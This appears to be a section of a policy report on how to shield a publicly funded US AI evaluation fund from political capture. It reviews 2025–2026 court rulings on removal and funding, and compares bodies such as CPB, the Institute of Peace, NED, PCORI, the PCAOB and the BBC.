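
Either party could turn against an AI evaluation fund if its findings threatened a favoured company or a national project, so the danger might not come from the same party as it did for CPB. The fund's designers would therefore have trouble predicting which Congresses would threaten it.

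## What American courts allow Congress to insulate

A fund's designers would want legal protections that hold whoever is in power, but the courts decide which ones Congress may give. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court largely ruled out the most familiar one, the rule that a President may dismiss certain officials only for stated causes.

### Why the President can now dismiss commissioners

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. The law allowed him to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices held that the Constitution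 entitled him to do this.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one President, who needs subordinates to help carry out the laws. Because voters hold the President responsible for what those subordinates do, Roberts argued, the President must be able to dismiss any he no longer trusts. Roberts cited a 1789 debate in the First Congress and *Myers v. United States* (1926), a case about a dismissed postmaster.

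*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) had upheld this same protection for FTC commissioners on the theory that their work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". The Court overruled whatever was left of that decision. It pointed out that today's FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in federal court, all of which it called executive functions.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, objected that no clause of the Constitution mentions removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause.

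The majority also doubted that independence had ever worked as intended, arguing that an agency insulated from the President is not insulated "from politics" because Congress gains the influence that the President loses. CPB's history partly supports this, since its directors held off the President in 2025 but Congress then withdrew its funding. Still, a body that depends on both the President and Congress may have more freedom than one that depends on only one of them, as Nixon found when senators bargained over his nominees to CPB's board.

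### The exception for the Federal Reserve

The Court made one exception on the same day. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause". The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while she challenged her dismissal.

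The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that, under the majority's decision, the President must give a governor he wants to dismiss notice and a chance to answer the charges. Courts can review his reasons, which must meet a "substantial threshold". The majority held that protecting governors from removal without cause is constitutional because the Federal Reserve descends from the First and Second Banks of the United States, which the founding generation deliberately kept at a distance from politicians. The Court did not decide whether Trump had good enough cause to dismiss Cook.

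An AI evaluation fund could hardly use this exception, because it would need its own founding-era precedent, and nothing obvious from the 1790s resembles independent testing of private companies' products. The exception also looks fragile. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

The justices also did not say whether Congress may still protect judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court, or "inferior officers", the lower-ranking officials whom agency heads appoint. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for the civil service. This uncertainty would not affect a private corporation's staff unless a court decided that the corporation was really part of the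 government.

### Does a grant-maker exercise executive power?

*Slaughter* applies to people who exercise executive power, a term the Court declined to define. The Court did say that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", and a fund that pays willing evaluators does not act against anyone. The Court added that not every office Congress creates carries such power, and named three bodies chartered by Congress: the Boy Scouts, Georgetown University and a society of florists.

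These examples are less reassuring than they look because CPB, unlike Georgetown, had directors appointed by the President and existed to distribute an annual appropriation.

*Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) considered the powers of the Federal Election Commission. In a passage that *Slaughter* cites, the Court described "investigative and informative" powers as ones that Congress could give to its own committees. Those powers would seem to cover testing AI models and publishing the results. But *Buckley* also held that only properly appointed federal officers may decide who is eligible for public campaign money, because that is a significant government duty. A fund that chose which evaluators received federal money would be doing something similar.

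Judges have disagreed about whether a body that compels nobody can exercise executive power. Congress founded the US Institute of Peace as an independent nonprofit corporation to study and help resolve foreign conflicts. After Trump dismissed its board, a district judge ruled in May 2025 that the institute did not exercise executive power. A month later an appeals panel provisionally took the opposite view, largely because the institute's work abroad touched on the President's control of foreign affairs. An evaluation fund that tested models for military or intelligence uses could face the same argument.

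A fund that only made grants would therefore probably fall outside *Slaughter*, but its designers could not rely on that. The answer becomes much clearer if the body can compel companies to do things:

| What the body does | Is this executive power? |
|---|---|
| Pays willing evaluators and publishes results | Probably not, though *Buckley* leaves room for doubt |
| Runs a secure laboratory that companies use by choice | Probably not |
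| Assigns auditors to companies that must accept them | Very likely |
| Licenses the auditors whom companies must hire | Almost certainly |
| Demands access to a model on pain of a fine | Almost certainly |

The closest precedent for licensing is *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). Congress created the board in 2002 to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. It made the board a private nonprofit corporation and declared that it was not a government agency. Both sides nevertheless accepted that the board was part of the government for constitutional purposes, and the Court treated its members as federal officers.

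At the time, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, could dismiss board members only for cause, and the justices assumed that the President could dismiss its commissioners only for cause. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this double protection left the President too little control. It struck down the board members' protection but allowed the board to continue operating.

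*Slaughter* endorsed that remedy. If a court found a fund's removal protection unlawful, it would probably strike the protection and leave the fund running, under directors whom the President could dismiss at will. The fund would then be easier to capture, and its founders might have preferred no fund at all. Congress could guard against this by requiring the fund to close if a court strikes down the protection, but that would give the fund's opponents a reason to challenge the protection.

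Congress could instead divide the work between a government department, which would require audits and assign the auditors, and a private corporation, which would pay for test software, computing and research. The President would control the department, so a favoured company might still get a lenient auditor. But the corporation would not need the powers to require audits or assign auditors, so its independence would not depend on whether it could legally hold them.

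### When a private corporation counts as government

Congress declared in the 1967 Act that CPB was not a government agency. It later used almost the same words about Amtrak, the national passenger railway, but in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995) the Supreme Court held that those words did not settle whether Amtrak was part of the government for constitutional purposes.

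Michael Lebron, an artist, leased an advertising display in New York's Pennsylvania Station for a work attacking the Coors brewing family's politics, but Amtrak refused to show it. He sued under the First Amendment, which protects free speech against the government but not against private companies. The Supreme Court decided that a corporation is part of the government for this purpose if the government created it by special law, did so to further governmental aims, and kept permanent power to appoint a majority of its directors. Congress can still determine which ordinary statutes apply to such a corporation by how it labels it, but cannot exempt it from the Constitution.

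CPB fits this description closely because the President appointed every director, but no court ever settled its status. An evaluation fund set up the same way would probably count as government too. The First Amendment would then forbid the fund to reject evaluators because of their opinions, which would help them if a partisan board took over. But the fund probably could not claim free speech rights if the President or Congress tried to suppress one of its reports.

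Government status would also make *Slaughter* more likely to apply to the corporation's directors. The two tests are separate, however, since a body might be governmental under *Lebron* and still exercise no executive power.

The designers could keep the corporation outside *Lebron* by letting the President appoint no more than half of the board. The Carnegie Commission's 1967 plan, under which six presidential appointees would have elected six more directors, would arguably have met that condition, although a court might have considered the President's indirect influence over the election. Congress could let scientific academies or universities fill the other seats, but only if the directors did not hold significant government authority, because the Constitution prescribes how federal officers are appointed. Congress therefore has more freedom both in deciding who chooses the directors and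 in protecting them from removal if the fund has no compulsory powers.

### What the judge said about CPB's directors

CPB's lawsuit came a year before *Slaughter*. In June 2025, Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia avoided the constitutional question. He refused CPB an injunction even when he assumed it was a private corporation.

His main reason was that CPB's articles and bylaws did not mention removal when the White House sent its e-mails on 28 April. The power to appoint someone ordinarily includes the power to remove them. Under the District of Columbia's nonprofit law, whoever appoints a director may also dismiss that director without cause, unless the corporation's articles or bylaws provide otherwise.

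CPB replied that the ban on federal "direction, supervision, or control" overrode this rule. Moss assumed the ban covered the President, but noted that Congress had also given the President the power to appoint directors, which inevitably brings some influence. CPB also argued that, under the Act, a director could lose a seat only for missing meetings. Moss answered that this reading would protect even a director convicted of a felony.

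He thought CPB's independence was safer than its lawyers feared, partly because the corporation had always been free to restrict removals through its bylaws. Until recently, he said, it had "not vigorously protected its own independence". Its new rule requires two thirds of the other directors to consent to a removal, which would "in all likelihood" stop any further dismissals.

Moss also argued that a President could not change the board's policy through dismissals alone, because the Senate had to confirm each replacement. The President probably could not install temporary directors either, since the law on acting officials covers only executive agencies. If the board fell below three members, the bylaws let CPB's own president bring back former directors.

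This second argument is weaker if the President already finds some directors agreeable, because he then does not need replacements. He could dismiss six of the nine directors on a full board, keep the three he liked and nominate nobody, and under CPB's rules those three could conduct business.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* with quorum rules and supermajority votes, which limit what a depleted or one-sided board can do. If a fund needed five of its nine directors present to act, three directors could not take it over. But a President could then paralyse the fund by dismissing five. For a fund that supports working laboratories, paralysis might be nearly as bad as capture unless existing grants continued automatically.

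Finally, Moss found no urgent harm. CPB could still operate, and nobody had yet tried to seize its offices or fill the disputed seats. He left CPB free to ask again if the government interfered further. Both sides agreed to seek a final judgment, but CPB's dissolution came first, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case as moot on 14 January 2026.

The opinion is therefore only one judge's preliminary view. Its practical advice that a new fund should restrict removals in its articles before its first director takes office still seems sound, but *Slaughter* makes the value of such a rule uncertain. If the directors exercise executive power, a private bylaw cannot give them a protection that Congress could not, but otherwise ordinary corporate law should apply.

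### Grantees' right to speak

NPR and PBS won a clearer victory in *National Public Radio, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a challenge to Trump's order to end their federal funding. On 31 March 2026, Judge Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the order violated the First Amendment and permanently barred the agencies in the case from carrying out its instruction to stop funding the two broadcasters.

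The government did not dispute that the order was based on viewpoint. It argued that nobody has a right to a subsidy, and relied on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning services on condition that the funded projects did not promote abortion. Moss accepted that the government may define a programme, insist that recipients spend the money on it, and pay for its own messages. But the order excluded two named speakers from every federal grant, even grants for music and children's television, because of what they had already said. It set no conditions for any particular programme. Moss called the exclusion retaliation, which a plaintiff proves by showing that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking again, and that the speech caused the response.

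The same reasoning should protect an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result about an AI model. A President could not lawfully order every agency to stop funding the evaluator because of that result. The protection extends to government contractors, so an evaluator that sold tests to a department would also have some protection. The department could still decide what to publish in its own name.

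Proving motive would usually be much harder than it was for NPR. Trump had put his reasons in a signed order and a published fact sheet, and Moss found it "difficult to conceive of clearer evidence". A more careful administration would leave no such record. The National Endowment for the Arts gave no explanation in its letter rejecting an NPR application in July 2025. An evaluator that received a similar letter, without an order like Trump's to point to, would need other evidence of motive.

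The ruling also came too late for CPB. Moss dismissed the challenges to the part of the order addressed to CPB because the corporation had ceased to exist a month earlier, so no judgment against it could help anyone. The plaintiffs had sued within a month of the order, but the decision still took ten months.

The court entered a partial final judgment on 23 April 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's database entry, *National Public Radio, Inc. v. Trump*. The American Civil Liberties Union of D.C., which had supported the broadcasters in court, records in *National Public Radio v. Trump & Public Broadcasting System v. Trump* that the government did not appeal. The injunction therefore stands, but a district judge's opinion does not bind other judges, and without an appeal no higher court has endorsed it.

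### Fees without a yearly vote

The courts have given Congress more freedom in how it raises and commits money. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a regulator that draws its budget from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote by Congress. A dedicated fee for AI evaluation should be lawful on the same principle.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the rate of a fee on telephone companies. The fee goes into a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Each quarter, a private nonprofit company estimates how much the fund will need, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the rate. The challengers argued that Congress had given away its power to tax, first to the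 agency and then to the company. The Court disagreed because Congress had specified what the money was for and limited it to what was "sufficient" for those purposes, and because the company only advised the FCC.

Congress could charge AI developers a fee that rises and falls with the cost of testing. A private evaluation corporation could propose the rate, but a government agency would probably have to approve it. After *Slaughter*, that agency's leaders would almost certainly answer to the President, who could underfund the corporation by having them approve a low rate. Congress could avoid this by fixing the rate in the statute, but the industry's costs change so quickly that the rate might soon be wrong, and any later Congress could repeal it.

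### Money that Congress votes and the President withholds

A President may also try to use a pocket rescission to stop money that Congress has approved. The Impoundment Control Act lets him withhold money for 45 days after he asks Congress to cancel it. In a pocket rescission, he makes that request so late that the fiscal year ends, on 30 September, before the 45 days are up. Money available only for that year then expires, even if Congress never votes on the request.

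Trump did this in late August 2025 with about $4.9 billion of foreign aid. Aid organisations sued, and a district judge ordered the administration to commit the money. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended that order as it applied to about $4 billion, and the deadline for using the money passed four days later. In a brief order that it called preliminary, the Court said the government had made a sufficient showing that the Impoundment Control Act bars private groups from bringing such a suit.

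The administration says the Act allows late requests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, considers the tactic illegal. In 2025 the GAO also found that the administration had unlawfully withheld money for medical research and other programmes. The Act lets the head of the GAO sue to release funds, but GAO heads have hardly ever used that power. If recipients cannot sue, an evaluator waiting for its grant would depend on the GAO to do so.

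Suing over a grant already awarded is not much easier. In an August 2025 decision about medical research, the Supreme Court indicated that researchers must take claims over cancelled grants to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally cannot order an agency to resume a grant, so a laboratory might lose its staff before it wins damages.

A CPB-style corporation could be less exposed to these tactics than a grant programme inside a department. If a law required the Treasury to pay the corporation the whole sum on the first day of the fiscal year, a President would have nothing left to withhold in August. Congress could also make the money available until spent, so it would not expire.

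Neither device protects money for later years, and the Constitution gives a fund almost no help with that. The fund's directors would have weak protection, which depends on how the Supreme Court, yet to settle the question, defines executive power. Its grantees could defend their right to speak, at least against a President who stated his reasons for acting against them. But Moss distinguished Trump's order from a decision by Congress to stop subsidising broadcasting altogether, and Congress can likewise stop funding AI evaluation whenever it has the votes.

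## How other publicly backed bodies have fared

Because CPB had only one design, its end cannot show which parts of that design mattered. Several other bodies that spend public money at arm's length came under pressure in 2025 and 2026, in most cases from the same administration. They differ in who appoints their boards and where their money comes from.

### How officials took over the Institute of Peace

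On paper, the US Institute of Peace had better protection than CPB. Congress created it in 1984 as an independent nonprofit corporation and funded it each year. The President appointed 12 of its 15 board members with the Senate's consent, but could dismiss them only in ways specified by law, a limit that CPB's law lacked. The other three seats belonged to the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Defense and the president of the National Defense University, according to *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025), an order of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit.

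On 19 February 2025 President Trump ordered the United States Institute of Peace to shrink to the minimum required by law. On 14 March he dismissed the board's appointed members without citing any of the permitted grounds. The three officials who remained on the board replaced the institute's president and handed its headquarters to the government's property agency. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* recounts that on 17 March government agents, including DOGE staff, entered the building and expelled the old leadership. Judge Beryl Howell, who heard the case, noted that the confrontation had involved law enforcement officers from three agencies.

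The institute's three reserved seats made this possible, because the members who remained all worked for the President. When the White House tried to dismiss three of CPB's five directors, the remaining two were not his subordinates and kept resisting. The designers of an AI evaluation fund might want to reserve seats for officials whose departments use the results, such as the Commerce Secretary, but those officials could attend meetings without a vote.

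The courts gave the institute little practical help. Howell refused an emergency order on 19 March, partly because she could not yet tell whether the institute belonged to the executive branch. Its founding law described it as independent and its staff as non-federal, but Cabinet members sat on its board and it answered public requests for government records. On 19 May she ruled for the dismissed members and declared the takeover void. The appeals court suspended her ruling on 27 June, then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Supreme Court ruled for the President in June 2026, which makes the dismissed members' case harder.

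The Trump administration fired almost all of the US Institute of Peace's staff and named its building after Trump, according to PBS's *Trump eyes former Institute of Peace building for new Board of Peace*. A White House spokesperson called the institute a "bloated, useless entity" that had spent $50 million a year without delivering peace, Michigan Public (2025) reported. In January 2026, officials were considering the building as a base for the Board of Peace, which Trump had recently launched. Lawyers for former staff objected that the institute's acting president had signed a ten-year deal with the State Department, according to Miolene (2026), in *USIP lawyers warn Trump administration's 10-year deal breaks court orders*.

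CPB's directors feared political capture when they chose to dissolve the corporation rather than keep it as a shell. A captured evaluation fund could do more harm than a closed one, because people might keep trusting results published under its name.

### How the administration withheld the Endowment's money

The National Endowment for Democracy, which funds groups that promote democracy abroad, is a private nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors, so the President could not take over its board. Congress recognised it by law in 1983 and has funded it every year since.

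The National Endowment for Democracy's weak point was that its money passed through the executive branch. Under the 1983 law, the State Department "shall make an annual grant" to the endowment and may not attach requirements beyond those in the law. The court opinion in FindLaw's *National Endowment for Democracy v. United States of America* describes the steps. After Congress appropriates the money, the White House budget office releases it to the State Department on a schedule. The department commits it to the endowment, which then draws it from a Treasury account as it spends. Until 2025, the endowment had always received its full appropriation within the year.

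In late January 2025, about $97 million the endowment had asked to draw did not arrive, and the State Department delayed committing another $72 million. The endowment put many staff on leave and defaulted on obligations to grantees. It sued on 5 March, and the $97 million arrived five days later. The department then demanded a "waiver" before paying out $450,000, but dropped the demand within about a week. In April and May, the budget office released money for 30 days at a time instead of for the year.

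By early June the State Department had committed only about $220 million of the year's $315 million. Government lawyers said the other $95 million would wait until the next fiscal year. They could argue this because Congress had made the money "available until expended", with no expiry date. The lack of a deadline protects money from a pocket rescission, but it also gave the administration a respectable reason for delay. An evaluation fund with such money would therefore also need a fixed payment date.

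Judge Dabney Friedrich did not believe the government lawyers' explanation. The State Department's spending plan had made the uncommitted money "subject to review for alignment with Administration priorities", and the White House budget director had asked the Senate to defund the endowment because its grantees had allegedly called for the prosecution of Trump's allies. On 11 August she ordered the administration to stop withholding the money. She relied heavily on the clause against extra requirements, which the government's lawyers conceded ruled out policy conditions. An evaluation fund would benefit from a similar clause because it would be more specific than CPB's general ban on federal "control" and easier for a judge to apply.

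But by August the endowment had laid off 100 people, about 35% of its core staff, and could not fund 226 grants it had already approved. An AI evaluator that lost a third of its staff for half a year would miss several generations of models.

The injunction also covered only the 2025 money. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Endowment for Democracy v. United States of America*, the endowment complained in March 2026 that the government was withholding about $105 million of the next year's money, even though Congress had voted $315 million on 3 February and set a 60-day deadline for releasing it. The endowment asked for a second injunction, then withdrew the request before the judge ruled. The government moved to dismiss the case in May, and the court had not ruled on the motion by late October.

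### Why Congress kept paying

The endowment had enough support in Congress to survive. In January 2026 Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, proposed barring any money for it. The House rejected his amendment by 291 votes to 127 and then passed the spending bill by 341 to 79, according to USGLC's *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending*. IBTimes UK's *Full List 81 House Republicans Who Voted Against Defunding 315M Democracy Fund* reports that 81 Republicans voted against the amendment. Most Republicans who voted therefore sided with Crane, and the endowment depended on a minority of the majority party. A Senate attempt to remove the $315 million from the final law also failed at the end of the month.

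Its opponents made much the same complaint as CPB's. Crane accused it of "global censorship, domestic propaganda, and regime change politics". *KEY VOTE* (2026), a notice from the conservative lobbying group Heritage Action, called it a major driver of "the Left's censorship and propaganda machine" and said the group would count the Senate vote in its ratings of senators.

The endowment had stronger support on the right than CPB did, partly because it distributes much of its money through four institutes, one affiliated with each main party, one with business and one with organised labour. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the main business lobby, told House members that it "strongly opposes" Crane's amendment and reminded them that Ronald Reagan had created the endowment. In February Mario Diaz-Balart, the Republican in charge of the endowment's budget in the House, said that it had made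 mistakes but was "quick to recognize and rectify" them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Spending Panel Defends International Aid Agency Targeted by GOP* (2026).

The votes also differed because a Republican could oppose Crane's amendment, which concerned the endowment and similar spending, without defying the President over a whole package. CPB's money was one item in a long list of cuts that Trump had personally requested. Some of the 81 might have voted differently if the endowment had been on that list.

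The National Endowment for Democracy survived, but its grantees were left in poor condition. Owen Kirby, a former employee of the International Republican Institute, writes in *Whither the National Endowment for Democracy?* (2026) that the institute lost 70% of its income overnight when the government cut its other grants for promoting democracy. It dismissed 85% of its staff. Kirby also criticises the endowment, arguing that a growing share of its money pays for rents and executive salaries in Washington and that Congress funds it out of habit. His complaint is a fair warning about insulation in general, since a body with dependable money can put off asking whether its work is still useful.

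The Legal Services Corporation, which funds lawyers for poor people in civil cases, is a harder case to explain because its design is so close to CPB's. Congress founded it in 1974 as a private nonprofit. The President appoints all 11 directors with the Senate's consent, no more than six may belong to one party, and Congress decides its funding every year. Trump's 2026 budget proposed closing it, as his earlier budgets had, but Congress kept funding it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists it among the bodies the bill would fund.

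The Legal Services Corporation supports about 130 local legal aid organisations, which together cover every state, so its money is spread as widely as CPB's was. Its critics have also already won much of what they wanted. In 1996 a Republican Congress cut its budget by almost a third and barred its grantees from bringing class actions (lawsuits on behalf of large groups), even with money from other donors. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down a related restriction on challenges to welfare laws, but most of the other restrictions remained.

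Congress could treat an evaluation fund the same way. It might keep the fund open but bar it from testing models used by the armed forces, or from publishing results that name a company. The fund would still count as a success in survival statistics.

### Fees that need no yearly vote

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) pays for studies that compare medical treatments. Congress created it in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and declared, in words much like those it had used for CPB, that it was not a government agency. The head of the Government Accountability Office (the Comptroller General), not the President, chooses all the board members except the heads of two federal health agencies or their deputies.

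Most of PCORI's income does not depend on a yearly vote either. Insurers and employers' health plans pay a fee of a few dollars a year for each person they cover, and the Treasury adds a sum fixed by law. Congress renewed this arrangement for ten years in 2019. PCORI went through 2025 without a public attack comparable to the one on CPB, although Republicans had spent years trying to repeal the law that created it.

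This is probably the most useful American model for an evaluation fund, but each of its protections has a limit. The President appoints the Comptroller General, with the Senate's consent, from names that congressional leaders recommend. The term is 15 years, so most Presidents never make this appointment, but the last term ended in December 2025. The fee also expires, and a body that must ask for renewal every ten years has a strong reason to avoid making enemies in the year before the deadline.

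Congress also limited what PCORI could conclude. Critics of the 2010 law feared that officials would use PCORI's research to ration care, so the law forbids PCORI to use a cost per year of healthy life as a threshold for recommending treatments. The law also reserves board seats for insurers and for makers of drugs and medical devices, whose products PCORI studies. These concessions helped make PCORI acceptable, and AI developers could reasonably ask for seats on the same grounds.

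The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit listed companies, also collects a fee, which listed companies and stockbrokers pay according to their size. The audit firms do not pay it, so a firm gains nothing by threatening to take its business elsewhere. But the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints all five board members and approves the PCAOB's budget each year.

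In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill containing a clause that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the commission. The bill used a budget procedure that needs only 51 votes in the Senate. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, concluded that the clause did not qualify for that procedure, and senators dropped it. The PCAOB survived because its opponents lacked the 60 votes needed to abolish it, whereas CPB's opponents needed only 51 because they were cancelling money rather than abolishing a body. Repealing the fee alone might have qualified for the budget procedure, since it would directly change the government's income.

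The fee did not protect the PCAOB's leaders, and in practice the board changes direction with the presidency. In July 2025 its chair left at the request of the commission's new chairman, and by early 2026 the commission had appointed a new chair and several new members. Under Democrats in 2021, the commission had similarly removed the previous chair and begun replacing the rest of the board.

Between 2015 and 2017, employees of KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB was about to inspect. The lists came from former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired and from a current PCAOB employee who wanted a job there. KPMG used them to review and improve the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived, and in 2019 it paid $50 million to settle the commission's case. An AI developer that learned the contents of a secret benchmark could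 similarly prepare its model before the evaluation. Neither a fee nor a well-chosen board would prevent this if evaluators go on to work for the companies they test.

### A referee that both sides paid for

Of these bodies, the Health Effects Institute does the work most like AI evaluation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry set it up in 1980 because neither trusted the other's research on the health effects of exhaust. They split its core costs equally. One committee chooses and oversees the studies, a separate one reviews the results, and the institute publishes the study and the review even if a sponsor dislikes them.

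The institute's most important test came from a dispute over confidential data. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted of six American cities than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised their subjects privacy. Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

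The institute chose a team with no part in the original work and gave it access to the records of both studies. The team first checked the data and tried to reproduce the published figures, then tested other statistical methods and possible explanations. In 2000 it reported that the main results held up. It also newly found that the link was stronger among people with less education. Some critics still opposed the limits, but they could no longer plausibly claim that nobody independent had checked the data.

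An AI evaluator could use the same procedure when a developer and an outside tester disagree about a dangerous capability. Someone both sides accept would examine the model and the test records in private and publish the conclusion, so the developer would not have to hand its model to a critic.

Equal funding works because the two sponsors want different things. If the EPA pressed the institute to exaggerate a risk, the carmakers would object, and the EPA would object to pressure to understate one. The arrangement would be much weaker for AI if a government regarded a leading developer as a national asset, because both sponsors might then prefer a reassuring result. Either sponsor can also stop paying, and half of the institute's core funding comes from an agency whose head the President can replace at will.

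### A shared database on a government contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme gives every publicly known software flaw its own number, so that security teams can be sure they are talking about the same flaw. The MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, has managed the programme since 1999 under a federal contract. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks, pays for it.

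On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the programme's board that its contract would expire the next day. The warning leaked and alarmed security professionals, who feared that new flaws would go unnumbered. The agency extended the contract by 11 months just before it ran out. Some board members announced a separate foundation to take over the programme, so that it would no longer depend on a single government.

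Nobody in politics seems to have disliked the list, but it nearly lost its funding while the administration was cutting contracts generally, and officials acted only after its users complained. This risk differs from the ones CPB's designers worried about. Test software and computing for AI evaluators could lose funding in the same way, since few members of Congress would notice a lapsed contract.

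### The BBC's licence fee

The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) has the kind of income that the Carnegie Commission wanted for American public television. Households that watch live television or use the BBC's streaming service pay a yearly licence fee, which brings in about £3.8 billion. The BBC exists under a Royal Charter, a founding document that the government issues in the monarch's name. The current charter runs from 2017 to the end of 2027.

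Ministers cannot easily cut the BBC's income in response to a single news broadcast, but they still have a good deal of influence over that income because the government sets the licence fee. In 2015 the government pressed the BBC to take on the cost of free licences for people over 75, after a few days of private negotiation. In 2022 it froze the fee for two years during the highest inflation in four decades, which was a large cut in real terms.

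The government also recommends who should chair the BBC's board and fill four of its other seats, while the BBC chooses the remaining members, up to nine. Ministers therefore choose only a minority of the board, but their appointments still cause trouble. Richard Sharp resigned as chairman in 2023 after an inquiry found that, when applying for the job, he had failed to disclose his role in helping Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, arrange a loan.

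In November 2025 the BBC's director-general and its head of news resigned over the misleading editing of a speech by Trump, who sued the BBC the following month. In December the government also began its review of the BBC's charter, asking in a consultation, among other things, whether advertising or subscriptions should replace part of the licence fee. The BBC therefore had to defend the terms on which it exists during its worst crisis in years. A ten-year charter gives a body long periods of calm, but its designers cannot prevent a renewal from coinciding with a crisis.

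### What best explains survival

The table puts CPB beside the bodies that faced pressure or were exposed to it.

| Body | Who chooses the board | Main source of money | What happened in 2025 and 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPB | President and Senate | Appropriation voted two years ahead | Dismissals, order on grants, rescission | Defunded, then dissolved itself |
| US Institute of Peace | President and Senate; three officials sit by right | Yearly appropriation | Dismissals, seizure of headquarters | Taken over |
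| National Endowment for Democracy | The board itself | Yearly appropriation, paid through the State Department | Money withheld; votes to defund it | Funded, after heavy staff losses |
| Legal Services Corporation | President and Senate | Yearly appropriation | Budget request to close it | Funded |
| PCORI | Mostly the Comptroller General | Fee on health plans, plus Treasury money | No major public attack in 2025 | Funding in law until 2029 |
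| PCAOB | Securities and Exchange Commission | Fee on listed companies and brokers | Abolition clause; chair pushed out | Survived under new leaders |
| MITRE's flaw database | MITRE's own trustees | Federal contract | Contract almost expired | Extended for 11 months |
| BBC | Ministers recommend a minority | Licence fee | Resignations, lawsuit, charter review | Charter runs to end of 2027 |

All three bodies with a dedicated fee still exist, but the fee may not be the reason. The endowment and the Legal Services Corporation survived on funding that was voted on each year, and the PCAOB survived because of a Senate rule. A dedicated fee probably matters most in years when nobody is organising a repeal.

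The method of appointment is a better guide to capture. The administration took over or reshaped the institute and the PCAOB, where the President or his appointees could choose the leaders. They could not choose the endowment's leaders, and the administration targeted its funding instead. The method of appointment explains much less about termination, because the President appoints the Legal Services Corporation's board and Congress still kept the corporation.

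Low visibility has a mixed record. It may have protected PCORI, which few voters have heard of. It did not protect the Institute of Peace, which was also little known, and it was part of the software list's problem.

Support from both parties seems to best explain why some bodies kept their funding. The endowment and the Legal Services Corporation had such support, while few Americans depended on the institute's work. CPB fits this explanation less well. It had stations in every state and a long record of Republican votes, but that support was not enough once the President made the cut a test of party loyalty. Banks, insurers, hospitals and the armed forces might be useful allies for an evaluation fund if they relied on its tests, and they would probably be harder to dismiss as partisan than AI researchers.

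Eight bodies are too few to settle the question. Four explanations, each either present or absent, make 16 possible combinations, so at least half have no example. A feature could also match the failures by coincidence. If CPB and the institute count as the two failures, a feature that two of the eight bodies share by chance has a 1 in 28 chance of belonging to exactly those two. A researcher who tries ten unrelated features of this kind therefore has about a 30% chance of finding at least one coincidental perfect match. Counting the PCAOB's change of leaders as a third failure would also change the results.

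The cases are not independent either, since one administration chose most of the targets and may have left some bodies alone because it expected to lose. Bipartisan support is also hard to measure before a vote reveals it. Some outcomes were very close. The House first passed the rescission bill by only two votes, so CPB might easily have kept its funding.

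## What has happened to government AI testing offices

None of the eight bodies in that comparison tests AI. Two government offices do, one American and one British, and both date from November 2023. Neither has its own board, charter or income, so their record mostly shows what happens to an AI evaluator with very little protection from political pressure.

### How the American office lost the word "safety"

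The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute on President Biden's instructions and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress never passed a law establishing the institute. It tested models under voluntary agreements, starting with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and ran some early tests jointly with UK AISI.

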